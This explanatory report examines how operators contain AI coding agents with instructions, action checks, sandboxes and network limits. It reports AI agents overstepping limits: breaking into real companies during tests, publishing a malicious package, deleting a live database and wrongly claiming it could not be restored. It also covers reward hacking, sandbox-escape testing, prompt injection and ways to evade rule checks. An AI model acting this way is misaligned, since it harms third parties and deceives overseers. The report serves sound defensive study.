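# Matching containment to the capability and autonomy of AI agents

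## The four containment tiers and the failures they are meant to stop

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps. It runs commands, edits files and sends network requests until it finishes a task or gives up. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts his wording because it covers many kinds of system but is precise about how they run.

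Containment limits what an agent can do, or is likely to do, so that its errors and other people's abuse of it cause little harm. Operators, the people and organisations that run agents, can choose from four containment tiers, each of which stops only some failures. Instructions are written statements of what the agent may do. In action checks, a rule, a person or a second model judges each action before it runs. In isolation, an operating system or virtual machine confines the agent's processes. Egress limits control where the agent's network traffic may go.

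### One coding task, step by step

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to fix a test that fails because the shop's code miscounts delivery days over a weekend. The work involves four components. The model, which usually runs on its provider's servers, reads and produces text. A program on the developer's computer, often called the harness, passes text to the model and runs the tools. The machine holds the files and executes the commands, and the network connects the machine to everything else.

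*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how these parts interact in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of tools, a description of the sandbox (the confined environment in which the agent's commands run), the current folder and finally the developer's request. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, which is text that specifies a tool and how to use it.

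In the delivery-date task, the first tool call might be to run the tests. The harness runs them, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The model then requests the file with the date calculation, an edit to that file, and a calendar package that the project lacks. The machine has to download the package from a public registry. The tests pass on the next run. The model writes a closing message, and control returns to the developer. This task took a handful of tool calls, but Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds in a single turn.

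In this sequence, the model only produces text, and the harness turns that text into actions. An operator can therefore intervene at four points, each covered by one containment tier: when text enters the model, when the harness determines whether to run a call, when the machine executes the command, and when traffic leaves the machine.

### Who enforces each tier

| Tier | What enforces it | Can the agent alter it? | What it mainly changes |
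|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Nothing outside the model | Yes: later text can override them, and the agent can often edit the files that hold them | How likely an act is |
| Action checks | The harness, a person or a second model | Sometimes: if it can edit the settings or mislead the reviewer | How likely an act is, with some exceptions |
| Isolation | The operating system, container software or virtual machine | Only through a software flaw or a faulty setting | What is possible |
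| Egress limits | A firewall or proxy, best kept outside the sandbox | Only through a software flaw or a faulty setting | What is possible |

Instructions include the provider's general prompt and the files in which a team writes its rules for a project. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads such files at the start of every session, and Anthropic's documentation on memory describes them as "context, not enforced configuration". Pirch and colleagues similarly conclude that, in a family of open-source agents, security guidance in a text file works only through the model, so text that arrives later can override it. Instructions can also describe a limit that is enforced separately. Codex's prompt describes the sandbox to the model, but the operating system enforces it and would continue to do so if someone deleted the description.

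Action checks run alongside the agent. They can be fixed rules, prompts that ask a person for approval, or classifiers, which are models that sort actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Anthropic explains in its permissions documentation that Claude Code, not the model, enforces the rules, so a written instruction may change what the model attempts but never what Claude Code allows. A rule about a shell command matches the text of the command, so the same program can avoid a match if it is started in a different form. For this reason, Anthropic does not treat such a rule as a security boundary. A rule that denies a whole tool is stricter because the agent can no longer call that tool, but another tool may do the same job. For example, an agent without its web-fetching tool can still reach the network if it can run shell commands.

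Isolation works below the harness. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the operating system by default lets Claude Code's shell commands read most of the computer but write only inside the current folder. Any program a command starts inherits the same limits, which matters because coding agents constantly start other programs, such as package installers. Containers and virtual machines confine more. A container gives a group of processes its own restricted view of files and network, and a virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system.

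Egress limits restrict outgoing network traffic. Claude Code sends traffic from its sandboxed commands through a proxy, a relay program that runs outside the sandbox and forwards only requests to domains on an approved list, called an allowlist. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, also recommends refusing all outgoing traffic by default, then allowing what the task needs.

Isolation and egress limits depend on each other. Anthropic warns that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out secret keys it finds in readable files, and that an agent with unrestricted file access could tamper with the system to gain network access.

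Operators often combine the tiers. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company combines command rules, approvals, a sandbox and a network policy when it runs Codex internally. The network policy allows connections to expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Administrators set requirements that users cannot override.

### What is likely and what is possible

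The most important difference among the tiers is that instructions and most action checks change how likely an agent is to do something, while isolation and egress limits change what it can do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that models are probabilistic, so prompts and training shape only what an agent tends to do.

To protect the shop's customer database, the developer could write "never touch the customer database" in the project's instructions, and the agent would probably comply nearly every time. If the developer instead keeps the database password off the machine and blocks connections to the database, the agent cannot change the records, even if a misreading, an attacker or the developer's own careless request would otherwise lead it to.

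Rashidi (2026) argues in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* that even a perfectly well-behaved model can do something dangerous if nothing around it constrains its actions, and that an attacker who has taken control of a model gains nothing if the surrounding system blocks the action.

The second half of the distinction holds only if the software is sound and the operator has set it up correctly. According to Anthropic's documentation, if Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, the default is to show a warning and run commands without it. An operator who wants Claude Code to stop instead has to change a setting. A sandbox also may not cover every tool an agent uses. Codex's sandbox applies to its built-in shell tool but not to tools that users add through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting outside programs to agents. Bolin writes that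 those tools must enforce their own limits.

Hard limits also block useful work. If the delivery-date test needed a courier's website, a strict allowlist would stop the agent from finishing. Operators respond by allowing more access, which the agent can use for harmful acts as well as useful ones.

### Six ways an agent can cause harm

The simplest failure is a mistake the agent makes with access it was given. The developer tells the agent to clear old test orders out of the project folder, and the agent deletes a file with the only copy of last year's sales figures. Isolation doesn't help, because the operator meant to give the agent access to that folder. An approval prompt might catch the error if the developer reads the command closely. A backup would probably help more than any of the tiers.

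An overeager act is one that nobody asked for, even if the agent does it well. For example, after correcting the delivery dates, the agent also publishes the new version to the live site. One measurement in Rashidi's survey of 39 papers found that such harmless-looking but out-of-scope acts occurred at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompts. None of the access-control papers in the survey addresses the problem. Isolation and egress limits stop an overeager act only if it needs access that the operator withheld, so here it matters whether the machine has the publishing password.

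Prompt injection is text placed in something an agent reads that makes the agent follow someone else's orders. Suppose the description file of the calendar package contains a sentence telling AI agents to send the project's configuration to an outside address, and the agent obeys. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) calls this the indirect form, in which the attacker supplies material that the agent processes. In the direct form, the attacker is the user. The paper also counts badly worded requests that derail an agent, but those fit better among mistakes because there is no attacker. Instructions and classifiers can make the agent less likely to obey injected text, and an egress limit can block the sending even when the agent obeys.

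Sometimes the harmful order comes from the user, who may be careless, deceived or malicious. For example, a new employee might copy "setup steps" from an anonymous forum post into the agent, including one that uploads the shop's access keys. Checks that compare an action with the user's wishes work poorly in these cases because, as Anthropic points out, a classifier has nothing unusual to catch when the user typed the instruction. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a malicious insider who asks an agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both.

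The remaining two failures are boundary crossings, in which an agent reaches something its operator meant to keep out of reach. A crossing can use a path the operator left open. An operator might block all traffic except to a code-hosting site, which the agent needs for downloads, and the agent might then post a log file with customers' addresses on a public page of that site. Because the firewall worked as configured, the fix is to change the configuration, for example by allowing downloads from the site and blocking uploads.

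A crossing can also happen through a software flaw. Even when every setting is right, a bug in the container software can let a command inside the container change files on the developer's own machine. Rashidi confirmed a 2024 flaw of this kind in runc, a component on which many agent sandboxes depend. The flaw, since patched, let a specially made container reach the host's files. Better configuration would not have removed the bug, so the operator needs a patch or a second barrier that does not share the flaw. *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), warns that more advanced agents might find and exploit such vulnerabilities themselves.

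These six failures overlap. Four are causes (mistakes, overeager acts, injections and harmful requests), and two are routes past a limit (open paths and software flaws). Any of the causes can result in an agent taking either route. An incident report that gives only the cause ("the agent was tricked") omits the route, which an operator needs to know to fix the boundary.

### Capability, propensity and autonomy

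How much containment an agent needs depends partly on three properties that people often confuse. Capability is what the agent can do if it tries. Propensity is how likely it is to try a given thing. Autonomy level is how much it does between human decisions or reviews. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* lists the first two as separate unknowns, noting that it is hard to predict before a test how proficient a model will be and whether it will pursue goals its developers did not intend.

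The shop's agent shows how each can change alone. If the developer replaces the model with one that is better at finding bugs in container software but no more inclined to look for them, and keeps the same approval settings, only capability rises. If the provider instead retrains the original model to publish unrequested changes less often, with its skills intact, only propensity changes. If the developer keeps the original model and switches off the approval prompts, the model's skills and inclinations stay the same, but it does far more before anyone looks.

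Codex users can make the last change in their configuration. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists three common approval policies: the agent asks before any command outside a trusted set, asks only when it needs to leave the sandbox, or never asks. A separate setting determines what the sandbox permits, from only reading files to unrestricted access. Autonomy and access can therefore vary independently. An agent that never asks for approval but can only read one folder is highly autonomous and can do little damage. An agent with full access that stops before every command has little autonomy but could do serious damage, so its safety depends on the person who reads the prompts.

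### Risk and blast radius

Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. The usual way to combine the two is to multiply them. If a task can go wrong in several ways, and failure *i* has probability *pᵢ* and causes damage *dᵢ*, the expected damage is

R = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ

The blast radius, *B*, is the most damage the agent could do with the access it has. No single *dᵢ* can exceed it, so

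R ≤ B × (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

In an invented example, the probabilities of an agent's possible failures add up to one in a thousand per task. If the agent can reach only a copy of the project, the worst outcome might be £500 of lost work, so the expected damage is at most 50 pence per task. If the same agent has the password to the live customer database, the worst outcome might be £1 million, and the bound rises to £1,000. Better instructions that made failures ten times rarer would lower it to £100, still 200 times the bound for the agent without the password.

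A low failure rate per task also protects an operator less as the agent does more tasks. At one failure per thousand tasks, the chance of at least one failure in a thousand independent tasks is about 63%.

Because the calculation gives an average, it can hide a loss that the shop could not survive, and a sensible owner may refuse to risk the database however small the probability of losing it. Blast radius is also hard to measure, because access can spread from one tool to other systems. The six agencies describe a procurement agent that has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and whose outputs other agents come to trust. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in its workflow gains all of that access. The ceiling also depends on the containment holding. If a flaw lets the agent out of its container, the blast radius becomes whatever the agent can reach from the host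 machine.

### Least privilege and enforcement out of reach

Least privilege, an older security principle, means giving a program only the access its task requires. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre applies this to agents by advising that they get the minimum access they need for the shortest time required. An agent doing the delivery-date task would get access to the project folder and the package registry, but no password for the live site. As an example of excessive access, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. They also recommend that operators forbid agents from changing their own privileges, since an agent that can grant itself access effectively has all the access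 it could grant.

The other principle is that enforcement "must reside in a privilege domain the agent cannot reach", as *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) puts it. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) equates sandboxing agents with the confinement problem in computer security, which is how to run a program without trusting it. Researchers formalised the requirements for confinement half a century ago, and operating systems meet them by keeping the enforcing code where ordinary programs cannot change it. Pirch and colleagues find that many open-source agents lack this separation and give the model's output, tools, memory and file access the same level of trust.

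In the shop's case, a firewall inside the agent's virtual machine fails this test if the agent has administrator rights there, while the same firewall on the host passes. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) extends the requirement to the logs and the agent's shutdown mechanism. Both should run on infrastructure and under accounts that the agent cannot use.

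## Instructions: what telling an agent its limits achieves

Instructions are the only containment tier that nothing outside the model enforces. They are also the easiest to put in place, and nearly every operator uses them. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic published measurements of how far a written limit changes an agent's behaviour, and accounts of four accidents in which one sentence of the instructions was false.

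### How a written limit acts on a model

A language model writes its output piece by piece. At each step it calculates how probable every possible next piece is, given all the text in its context. That context includes the system prompt, the general instructions that the harness places ahead of the user's request. If the shop's developer writes "never publish to the live site" there, the model becomes less likely to make a tool call that publishes and more likely to ask for permission, but it can still write the publishing command.

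The sentence has this effect because of training. A model first learns to continue all sorts of documents. Developers then train it on example replies that follow the rules in the prompt. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. If the system scores only the result, it can reward an attempt that broke a rule to get there, a problem developers call reward hacking.

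In September 2026, Anthropic reported a search for signs of this in its own training. In five models, a classifier flagged 1.7% to 4.1% of training episodes as cases where the model recognised a constraint, argued its way around it and acted against it. In the training of Claude Mythos 5, the most common argument was that the tests would not check. Most of these cases were mild, and they did not become more frequent as training went on. Anthropic also tested a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to be more willing to reward hack. In a simulated exercise, this version attacked a copy of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 38% of runs, although the prompt ruled out exploiting unrelated vulnerabilities. None of the production models did so. Whether a model follows an operator's rule therefore depends on training that the operator cannot inspect.

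For a written rule to work, the model must have it in context, treat it as true and act on it. Each of these can fail in the shop. During a long session, the harness may drop the rule when it condenses earlier text to save space. The agent may read hidden text in a package description and conclude that the developer has lifted the rule. Or it may repeat the rule correctly and then publish anyway, because publishing is the quickest way to finish. The rule also covers only what its writer foresaw. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at "routing around restrictions nobody thought to write down".

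In July 2025, an agent in a deployed product broke a clear and accurate instruction. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. According to his posts on X, he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software, and had told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the live database, then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This removes the agent's access to the live database, so it would work even if the agent ignored another freeze.

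### Siren: routine work next to a way out

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test of how often agents disregard limits, which a single deletion cannot establish. Anthropic built the test and now runs it on new Claude models before deployment. Each scenario gives an agent a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside the sandbox that would help the agent finish.

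Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, reports that Siren has 26 weakened sandboxes, including containers and virtual machines, and more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, so every model faces the same test. The bait is a file, a credential such as a password, or a simulated internet service. Some prompts add a deadline or a warning about the cost of failure. No prompt tells the agent to leave the sandbox or authorises it to use what is outside. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, reports that Anthropic ran the weakened sandboxes inside a second, hardened one so that the test could not affect real systems.

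In the shop, a comparable scenario would be an agent that needs a courier's test server to check its delivery dates but has no password for it. A faulty setting lets the agent read the developer's own password file. Siren records three outcomes:

- *Reaching outside* means that the agent accesses, or tries to access, something beyond the sandbox. The shop's agent would do this by opening the password file.
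- *Use* means that it makes use of what it finds there, for example by logging in with the password.
- *Misaligned use* means that no reasonable reading of the task allowed that use.

Anthropic tested six models without the safeguards it adds to released products. The four newest (Mythos 5.2 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models of the 5.5 series) reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Their rate of misaligned use was 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026) gives the same figures for Mythos 5 and the newest models. Faisal also cites a separate Anthropic evaluation with more than 1,800 escape scenarios, in which Mythos 5 used outside material 39% of the time and Mythos 5.2 did so 3.1% of the time.

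The newest models therefore still reach outside often, but between 2% and 8% of the times they do, it ends in misaligned use. That is a large improvement. 杨 reports that Anthropic has not fully established the cause, though its researchers think training on boundaries may have contributed. Reaching outside still matters to an operator, because an agent that opens the developer's password file has put the passwords into its context and sent them to the provider's servers, even if it never uses them.

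### What the wording changed

The researchers then named the type of sandbox in the system prompt and added six rules about its boundary, including one to "stop and say so when the task needs something you were not given". This made the models 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox. These are relative reductions, so a model that reached outside in 30% of scenarios would do so in 3% after a 90% reduction. The rate fell to about 2% or lower in the four newest models, according to 杨.

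Other parts of the prompt also affected how often models reached outside. Faisal reports that removing deadlines and cost warnings changed the rate by at most 6 percentage points. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or that told it to search thoroughly and report what it had checked, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. An agent told that it has "full control of this machine" and should look everywhere can easily treat an open path as part of the job. Operators still have good reasons to write such instructions, since they want an agent that keeps going when a first attempt fails.

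Anthropic also gave the models a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox. Without it, an agent that finds a weakness and cannot finish its task has to either use the weakness or give up. The tool lowered the rate at which the models reached outside the sandbox by 7 to 33 points.

The last experiment combined the boundary rules and the reporting tool with auto mode, Anthropic's classifier that checks actions before they run. The models then reached outside in 0% to 3.7% of scenarios. Misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5. Because auto mode was also checking actions, these results do not measure the effect of instructions alone.

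Siren's rates are also not estimates of how often agents cause trouble in ordinary work. Every scenario contains a weak sandbox and a temptation, and most ordinary tasks presumably contain neither. The chance of misaligned use in ordinary work is roughly

P(misaligned use) = P(weakness and bait are present) × P(misaligned use, given both)

Siren estimates only the last term. If one task in a thousand offered such an opening (an invented figure), a 1% rate in Siren would correspond to one misaligned use in 100,000 tasks. An operator with badly configured sandboxes would see more misaligned uses.

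Another difficulty is that a model may notice it is being tested, which O'Rahilly and Kaviani discuss in part of their report. The pseudonymous commentator claudenews (2026) reports in *When an agent can escape* that Anthropic accepts that newer models may behave more cautiously because they suspect a test. If so, some of the apparent progress would disappear in real use.

Anthropic deliberately weakened every barrier in the Siren experiment, so it cannot support Faisal's claim that clear rules "do more than any wall". Faisal attributes that lesson to Anthropic, but according to 杨, Anthropic concluded nearly the opposite, that these measures do not replace configuring a sandbox correctly and fixing its flaws.

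### Four evaluations with a false sentence in the prompt

The rules in Siren described the sandbox's limits accurately. In an earlier series of tests, Anthropic gave its models a description that was wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes how models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. (Its account leaves out a separate incident that UK AISI reported from its own testing of Mythos 5.)

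All four incidents occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. An outside company, Irregular, built the environments. Anthropic told the models in every prompt that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew. The prompts also did not specify which systems were in scope. Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards it adds to released products, as is usual when the aim is to measure what a model can do.

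In these incidents, the models crossed a boundary by an open path. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction explaining that the models did not "escape" their environment. The same kind of error left the path open each time, but the models responded differently to signs that their targets were real.

Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with a nearly identical name. In four runs, it recognised in its written reasoning that the website was real and attacked it anyway. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded user records and deleted an account. Anthropic later paused the transcript at various points and questioned the model. It answered 89% of the time that the company was real, and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. When Anthropic asked who had granted that authorisation,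 the model always conceded that its actions were not permitted.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. PyPI removed it within about an hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to enter the company's database. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet it was using was simulated, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, and it explained away nearly all later evidence to the contrary.

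An internal research model lost its target when the exercise machine shut down automatically. It tested whether the internet it could reach was real, concluded that this internet was a complete replica, and broke into an unrelated company's systems. Much later it recognised the name of a real company, declared that company out of scope and stopped.

The fourth incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so did not work. It tried to abandon the task seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine, changed settings and read one person's private information. Its reasoning treated the machines as part of the exercise and contained no questions about whether it had permission.

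### An operational failure or an alignment failure

In July, Anthropic blamed the first three incidents mainly on the test setup and the way the companies had run it, and less on the models' alignment. It argued that the prompt had misled the models, that the exercise was designed to have them attack something, and that realistic details are common in such exercises and so are weak evidence that a target is real. No model had pursued a goal of its own. The most recent of the three had stopped when it recognised a real company, which Anthropic saw as grounds for cautious optimism.

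In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew part of that judgement, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models had said they believed. It now identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to complete a task.

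An example with invented numbers shows where the two readings differ. Suppose a model trusts its prompt and puts the chance that it is on the real internet at 1% (odds of 1 to 99). It then sees a sign that is 20 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds rise to 20 to 99, or about 17%, so it is still reasonable for the model to think it is in a simulation. After three independent signs of that strength, the odds are 8,000 to 99, or nearly 99%. A false sentence in the prompt can therefore excuse a model for misreading the first sign, but not a long series of them.

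Anthropic's experiments indicate that Mythos 5 received a series of evidence that the systems were real and failed to update. The researchers showed the tool outputs from the incident to separate copies of the model, one at a time and without the preceding text. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled its evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. The research model showed a smaller bias. Its copies judged 66% of the evidence to be real, compared with 31% in the original run.

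The detail from July that the research model stopped also looks less encouraging now. When Anthropic replayed the model's transcript from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

Both readings can be true. The faulty network setup explains how the models could reach real companies, and their reasoning explains what they did after that. Anthropic still held in September that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. The false sentence was only part of the problem, since Opus 4.7 recognised that it was false and carried on. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents with access to transcripts and staff.

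### Which words would have stopped the models

Anthropic also replayed parts of the transcripts with small changes to the text to see what would have made each model stop. These replays are close to a direct test of whether written limits work.

| Model | What Anthropic added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real, just before it settled on its plan | It wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but went ahead as often as before (about 45%) |
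| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host was live on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of replays |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the task's scope, immediately before the action | It stopped in 90% of replays |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% of replays |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record showing that the company was years old | It acted against the site in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
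| Opus 4.7 | A notice from the site that access was not permitted | It acted against the site in 23% of replays, nearly always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | A message from the user's side prohibiting access | It left the site alone in every replay |
| Research model | Permission to end an impossible task without penalty | It gave up in every replay, within four turns of finding its target gone |

Hints had little effect on what Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 did, even when Mythos 5 acknowledged them in writing. Explicit statements had a large effect. For Opus 4.7, the useful statement was about permission, because the model had already identified the site as real. This result supports Anthropic's suggestion in July that a prompt clearly listing which systems were in and out of scope would probably have prevented the incidents.

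The effect of the reminder about scope faded quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before the action, but in only 55% when one turn separated them and 45% when two did. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity outweighs the instruction, and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. This matters for coding agents, which may take hundreds of actions after reading their rules once.

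However, the rules in Siren were in the system prompt from the beginning and reduced reaching outside by at least 68%. A rule may work better at the start than halfway through because the agent has not yet begun a course of action that it would have to abandon. An operator can state the limits at the start and also have the harness repeat them just before risky steps.

Giving the research model an acceptable way to stop had an effect similar to that of Siren's reporting tool. The early Opus 4.6 asked for such an option eight times and never got one. An instruction that only forbids things leaves an agent with an impossible task and nothing acceptable to do. Telling the agent how to stop, and making sure that the stop command works, is an easy improvement.

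All of these percentages warrant some caution because the replays start in the middle of a transcript, when the model's earlier actions already make similar actions more likely, and because other models graded most of the results. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate.

To test newer models from a fresh start, Anthropic built simulated versions of the exercise in which the only solution was out of scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly written that at least part of its surroundings was fake. Suspicion of a test can thus distort results in either direction, because a model may behave better if it thinks someone is grading its conduct and worse if it thinks nobody can get hurt.

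Results also vary a lot between tests. In another set of simulated tasks, which a model could finish only by probing or breaking its sandbox, Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape. In Siren, the same model made misaligned use of outside material in 12.7% of scenarios. An operator should not treat a low rate in one test as a fixed property of the model.

### Which failures a written limit reduces

The best evidence that instructions help concerns overeager acts. In Siren, agents that had harmless tasks and faced no attacker went too far in order to finish, and plain rules prevented most of this. The same rules make boundary crossings rarer, whether through open paths or software flaws, because an agent usually has to try a path before it gets through. But the path remains for the next agent, or for the few attempts in which the rule fails.

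Written limits do less to prevent mistakes. An agent that misidentifies the folder holding the test orders does not know it is about to break a rule, so the rule does not stop it. An instruction can still help if it prescribes a procedure, such as listing the files and copying them before deleting anything.

Neither Siren nor the replays tested prompt injection, so their figures cannot be applied to it. An attacker can rewrite an injected text until it works, whereas the bait in Siren was fixed. Harmful requests are harder still to control with instructions, because they come from the person giving the instructions. The provider's training and system prompt may lead the model to refuse, but a rule the user wrote offers no protection from that user.

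A false instruction can be worse than none. Telling Mythos 5 and the research model "you have no internet access" gave them a reason to dismiss every real website they encountered as simulated, which made the evidence that might have stopped them less convincing. A misconfigured firewall lets traffic through but doesn't change how an agent interprets what it finds. The instruction probably reassured people too. Nobody at either company checked all the routes to the internet before the tests or watched the logs during them, and the models were active for 10 to 34 hours per run.

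The remedy is to test a limit before describing it to the agent. The harness can try to open an outside connection and write the result into the prompt. When the operator is unsure, the prompt can name the permitted systems and tell the agent to stop if it reaches anything else, which is good advice whether or not the network is sealed. Anthropic has since set requirements for outside partners that run such tests. Faulty setups are not rare. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a review of recent internal evaluations found no model breaking through the company's sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources, but did find various misconfigurations that models had used.

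## Checks on actions: approval prompts, rules and classifiers

A check can stop an action that the agent's instructions failed to prevent. How well it works depends on what information is available to the judge (a rule, a person or a second model) and how closely the judge examines the command.

### One command under three checks

Suppose the shop's developer asks the agent to clear out old test orders. The agent queries the team's shared test database, finds 400 orders marked as tests, and proposes a command to delete them all. The developer meant only the 30 or so they had created themselves.

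A fixed rule compares the command with prewritten patterns. It can use the tool's name, the command's text and any file path or web address in it, but not what the developer asked for or who created the orders. The rule's author can therefore allow all deletions from this database, forbid them all, or have the harness ask each time. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes a checking program with these three outcomes. In the paper's test of 14 hand-picked tool calls, the program gave the expected answer in 13 and took 0.2 milliseconds per decision on average. In the other case, a rule against deleting the whole disk also matched a command to delete one temporary folder, so the program refused when it should have asked. The test is too small and selective to show much about coverage, but the error is typical of rules that match text.

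An approval prompt shows the command to the developer, the only one who knows what the request meant. But the command is a line of database code that doesn't show that 370 of the orders belong to colleagues. The developer would have to look this up, and might already have answered 39 other prompts that afternoon.

A classifier compares the command with the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that auto mode's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's comments so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve something. It also removes tool output, where injected text usually enters. In the shop, the classifier would see the request, the query and the deletion, but not the query's results, which list who created each order.

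The classifier is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the closest name. The classifier should block this because the job may be someone else's. By the same reasoning, it should block the deletion of 400 orders, but it might accept "old test orders" as permission.

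Claude Code first applies fixed rules, which allow read-only tools. Edits inside the project folder also skip the classifier, since users can review them through version control. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. Its fast first stage gives a yes-or-no verdict and errs towards blocking. A slower second stage reasons about whatever the first stage flagged. If the second stage blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user how to proceed, or ends the process if no user is present.

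### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file change, shell command and network request. Anthropic's usage data showed that people approved about 93% of these prompts. The company attributed this to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. The figure has since risen to 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

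A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention, because most commands are harmless. If two commands in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of them. Comparing this rate with how users answer other kinds of question is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do object when a question seems worth their time.

The best evidence is an experiment Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers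 had approved. Testers refused only six that auto mode allowed.

The testers' own code was not at risk, so developers working on their own projects may be more careful. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. Even so, a developer would have to be several times as attentive as these testers to match the classifier.

Many people avoid the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that automatically allowed some shell commands. Many of these rules covered interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Auto mode ignores broad rules like those for interpreters because they would let commands skip the classifier.

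Anthropic first addressed approval fatigue by prompting users less often. It added a sandbox where commands run without a prompt if they stay within its limits, and it reports that this cut prompts by 84%, but gives no sample or method for that figure. Fewer prompts don't necessarily mean that users judge the remaining ones better, although the decline over a session suggests that they might.

### How Anthropic measured auto mode

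Auto mode catches about 83% of overeager acts and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands, according to the usual figures. The two rates come from separate samples, which Anthropic describes in its account of the system.

| Sample | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 8.5% of harmless calls blocked | 0.4% of harmless calls blocked |
| 52 real overeager acts | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
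| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more of the dangerous acts through. The 17% is the least certain of these numbers because it represents about nine acts out of 52. If those 52 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample was not quite random, because Anthropic collected acts that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so it leaves out overeager acts that nobody noticed.

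In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

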